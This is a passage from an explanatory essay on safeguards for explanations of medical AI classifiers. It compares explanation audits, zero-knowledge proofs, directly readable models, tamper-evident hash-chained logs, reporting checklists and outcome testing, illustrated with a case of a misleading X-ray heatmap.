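They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should imitate the model within a region of cases similar to the patient's. An auditor can test the rule by finding other patients in that region and checking whether the rule predicts the model's decisions for them. If the region covers one patient in a thousand, a pool of 10,000 will contain about ten to compare. If it covers one in a million, the pool will probably contain none.

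Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an audit needs can grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the smallest region's share of the population. They also give an auditing method that works with about that many cases. The size of the regions is therefore the main obstacle to auditing.

The regions can be extremely small. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres and each person is described by d features. An explanation based on a weighted sum either misdescribes at least a sixth of its region or covers no more than 3^(1−d) of the population. That limit is about one person in 20,000 when d is 10, and one in 1.2 billion when d is 20. A chest X-ray has tens of thousands of features if each pixel counts as one, even after software shrinks the image for a typical classifier.

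Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy by auditing its explanations. Their proofs show something a little weaker, that for any given auditor, some combination of model and explanation will defeat it. They argue that heatmaps of real images cover tiny regions, but don't measure those regions. Auditing is more realistic for short tables of data, where one explanation can cover many people. Their analysis leaves out SHAP, because SHAP scores don't come with a region to test.

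An auditor who can choose inputs has a much easier job, because she can create a thousand variations of Ruth's scan instead of waiting for similar patients. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore recommend an independent auditor with greater access to the model. Bordt and colleagues pointed out that an auditor with that access can also look for errors directly.

ExpProof can prove that the maker ran LIME correctly, without customers having to pool cases. It doesn't replace an audit, which can test whether LIME's rule accurately describes the model.

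### Models that people can read directly

Some researchers would rather avoid separate explanations. In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for models that people can read directly. One of her examples was a list of three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences. It predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend.

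When the rules that produce a model's decision are also its explanation, the maker has no separate explanation method to manipulate. If a hospital could read the formulas of two classifiers that agree on all its patients, it would see at once that one used the sign of disease and the other used the marker on the X-ray.

Researchers disagree about how much this reduces accuracy. Rudin thinks the loss is often negligible when each feature means something by itself, as age and blood pressure do. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that today's most successful models often owe their performance to internal workings that nobody can read. Both may be right, because the loss depends on the data. No single pixel of an X-ray means much, so a short list of rules about pixels won't find a tumour. Rudin and others have built image networks that compare parts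 of a picture with examples from the training data, but a doctor still can't see exactly why the network treats two patches as similar.

A loss of accuracy also harms patients. Suppose a readable model misses 12% of cancers and an unreadable one misses 10%. Among 1,000 patients with cancer, the readable model misses 20 more. To make up for this, doctors who can read the model would have to catch at least 20 more missed cancers than they would with the unreadable one. The heatmap trials can't show whether they would, because they didn't test readable models.

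A readable model protects people only if the company that made it lets them read it. The company could keep the rules secret and show a misleading summary instead. Even if it publishes the rules, readers could overlook a harmful one in a long list.

### Logs that reveal later changes

Pan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, recommends that hospitals keep audit logs recording which version of the AI is in use and each time a clinician overrides it. To investigate a misleading heatmap, a hospital would also need the scan as it left the scanner, the file the classifier received, the settings of the heatmap method and the picture the doctor saw.

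A log is tamper-evident if nobody can change an old entry without leaving a trace. A common technique uses digital fingerprints, which are short codes that software computes from a file. Changing one pixel changes the fingerprint completely. The fingerprint of each log entry also depends on the one before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the procedure that computes the fingerprint. Changing an old entry therefore changes every later fingerprint. The hospital could still secretly recompute the whole chain, so it has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to an independent body. That body doesn't need to see any patient data.

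Such a log would help to distinguish the four versions of Ruth's case:

- If an outsider altered the scan, the file that the classifier received wouldn't match the scanner's file, even after an investigator repeated the hospital's routine processing.
- If the viewer update shifted the heatmap, the heatmap that the doctor saw wouldn't match the one that the software computed.
- If the heatmap was unstable, all the files would match, but the heatmap would move when an expert added slight noise to the scan.
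- If the maker had trained the model to hide the strip of text, all the files would match and the log would show nothing wrong. It would still identify the exact version of the model for an expert to examine.

A similar arrangement would have helped the Benavides family. If the car had sent a fingerprint of its crash snapshot to an independent body in 2019, the family's lawyers could have shown from the start that the snapshot existed. But a fingerprint can't restore a deleted file, so the log's owner also has to keep the files. Driving data recorders already have to resist tampering.

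Storage is a weak reason for not keeping heatmaps. An uncompressed greyscale heatmap of 512 × 512 pixels is about 262 kilobytes, so 100,000 of them would need about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Privacy is a more serious concern, because the log also has to include scans or link to them. To help a patient like Ruth, the hospital must also keep the log for much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum.

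### Checklists for developers and researchers

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, propose a 14-item checklist for anyone who develops or tests explanations for clinical software. Clinicians rate whether an explanation is relevant, makes medical sense and helps them decide what to do. Developers report how certain the explanation is, how much it changes with the design of the method, and what its limitations are. The researchers describe the checklist as provisional and plan to seek wider agreement through a panel of experts.

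The checklist covers plausibility better than faithfulness. For images, Brankovic and colleagues suggest measuring correctness by how well the heatmap overlaps with the true site of the disease. This tests only plausibility. None of the 14 items deals with tampering.

Brankovic and colleagues advise developers to show clinicians only highly relevant variables that they can act on, which could hide a fault. The advice makes sense for a crowded screen, but a strip of text at the edge of a scan is medically irrelevant, so a developer who followed it might remove the one clue that Ruth's radiologist needed. They partly compensate in the checklist by asking developers to look for bias and to compare the factors behind right and wrong predictions, but developers would have to do this with the full list of factors.

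Sarpong and Commey's checklist, published in 2026, has ten items and is meant for studies that use attributions. Researchers would report:

- the model, the exact output they are explaining, and what counts as a feature;
- any smoothing, clipping, thresholds or recolouring in the display;
- the reference point, how the method represents missing features, and any random sampling;
- the method's mathematical guarantees and its known weaknesses;
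- the result of a basic check, such as whether the heatmap changes when someone scrambles the model's weights;
- at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.

This covers the choice of method and the display. An expert with these details and access to the model could recompute the heatmap and see what a threshold had hidden. But the checklist has no item for methods that the researchers tried and dropped, so it wouldn't reveal that a maker had tested six and reported the most flattering. Sarpong and Commey propose it, but it is not an agreed standard. Both checklists also rely on honest answers unless a journal or regulator verifies them.

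### Testing results instead of explaining them

Afroogh and colleagues think the field should stop trying to earn users' trust with post-hoc explanations of complex models. They want experts to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making claims about how it works inside. They argue that if a simpler model used as an explanation fully matched the original, people could understand the original without it. If the match is imperfect or unknown, the explanation may be misleading.

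In medicine, Pan recommends first testing a model on patients from other hospitals, then running it on current patients without showing doctors its output, and only then studying how it affects care.

The strongest argument for this view is that a maker can't improve a model's results by changing its heatmaps. A classifier that misses cancers will do badly in a fair test, however convincing its explanations are. Trials have also found little evidence that heatmaps help doctors catch errors, so a hospital with a limited budget would probably protect more patients by paying for better tests of the model.

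A classifier can perform well on average and still have a serious fault. For example, it might miss every cancer in patients scanned on a rare type of machine. If these patients make up 1% of the total, a test with 500 cancer patients would include about five of them. Missing all five would lower the share of cancers detected by only one percentage point, which could be mistaken for chance. If heatmaps kept highlighting the machine's label, an engineer might decide to test those patients separately.

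Test results can also mislead, even with cryptographic protection. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a maker who knows the test data in advance can get a model certified as over 99% accurate when it is less than 30% accurate on new cases. The paper recommends using test data independent of the model and its training. A court can't learn from such tests why the model failed Ruth.

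Afroogh and colleagues also set a very high standard for explanations. An incomplete explanation can still correctly show that a strip of text matters, and an engineer can confirm this with scans that don't have the strip. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for finding faults, and they support technical research into how models work. The dispute is therefore about explanations for doctors and other users. So far, the evidence on heatmaps mostly supports their position.

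The table compares how far each safeguard would help with four problems.

| Safeguard | Altered image | Dishonest maker | Unfaithful explanation | Missing record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | No, the proof is valid for the altered image | Stops invented explanations and swapped models, but not a model trained to mislead | No | No, unless someone stores the proof and the explanation |
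| Smoothing or robust training | Makes the heatmap harder to move | No | Only if the cause is instability | No |
| Audit of pooled decisions and explanations | No | Only if each explanation covers many people | Only if each explanation covers many people | No |
| Audit with access to the model | Only if someone kept the original image | Can reveal bias and errors, but not which methods the maker rejected | Yes, in many cases | No |
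| Directly readable model | Leaves no separate heatmap to move, but the decision may still change | Yes, if the maker publishes the model | Yes, if people see the model itself | No |
| Tamper-evident log | Yes, if it starts at the scanner | Preserves evidence but doesn't reveal a misleading design | No | Yes, if the owner keeps the files and an outsider holds the fingerprints |
| Checklists | No | Only if the maker answers honestly | Partly, through tests of faithfulness | Partly, by documenting the settings |
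| Testing of outcomes | No, if the diagnosis stays the same | Can reveal an inaccurate model but not a misleading explanation | No | No |
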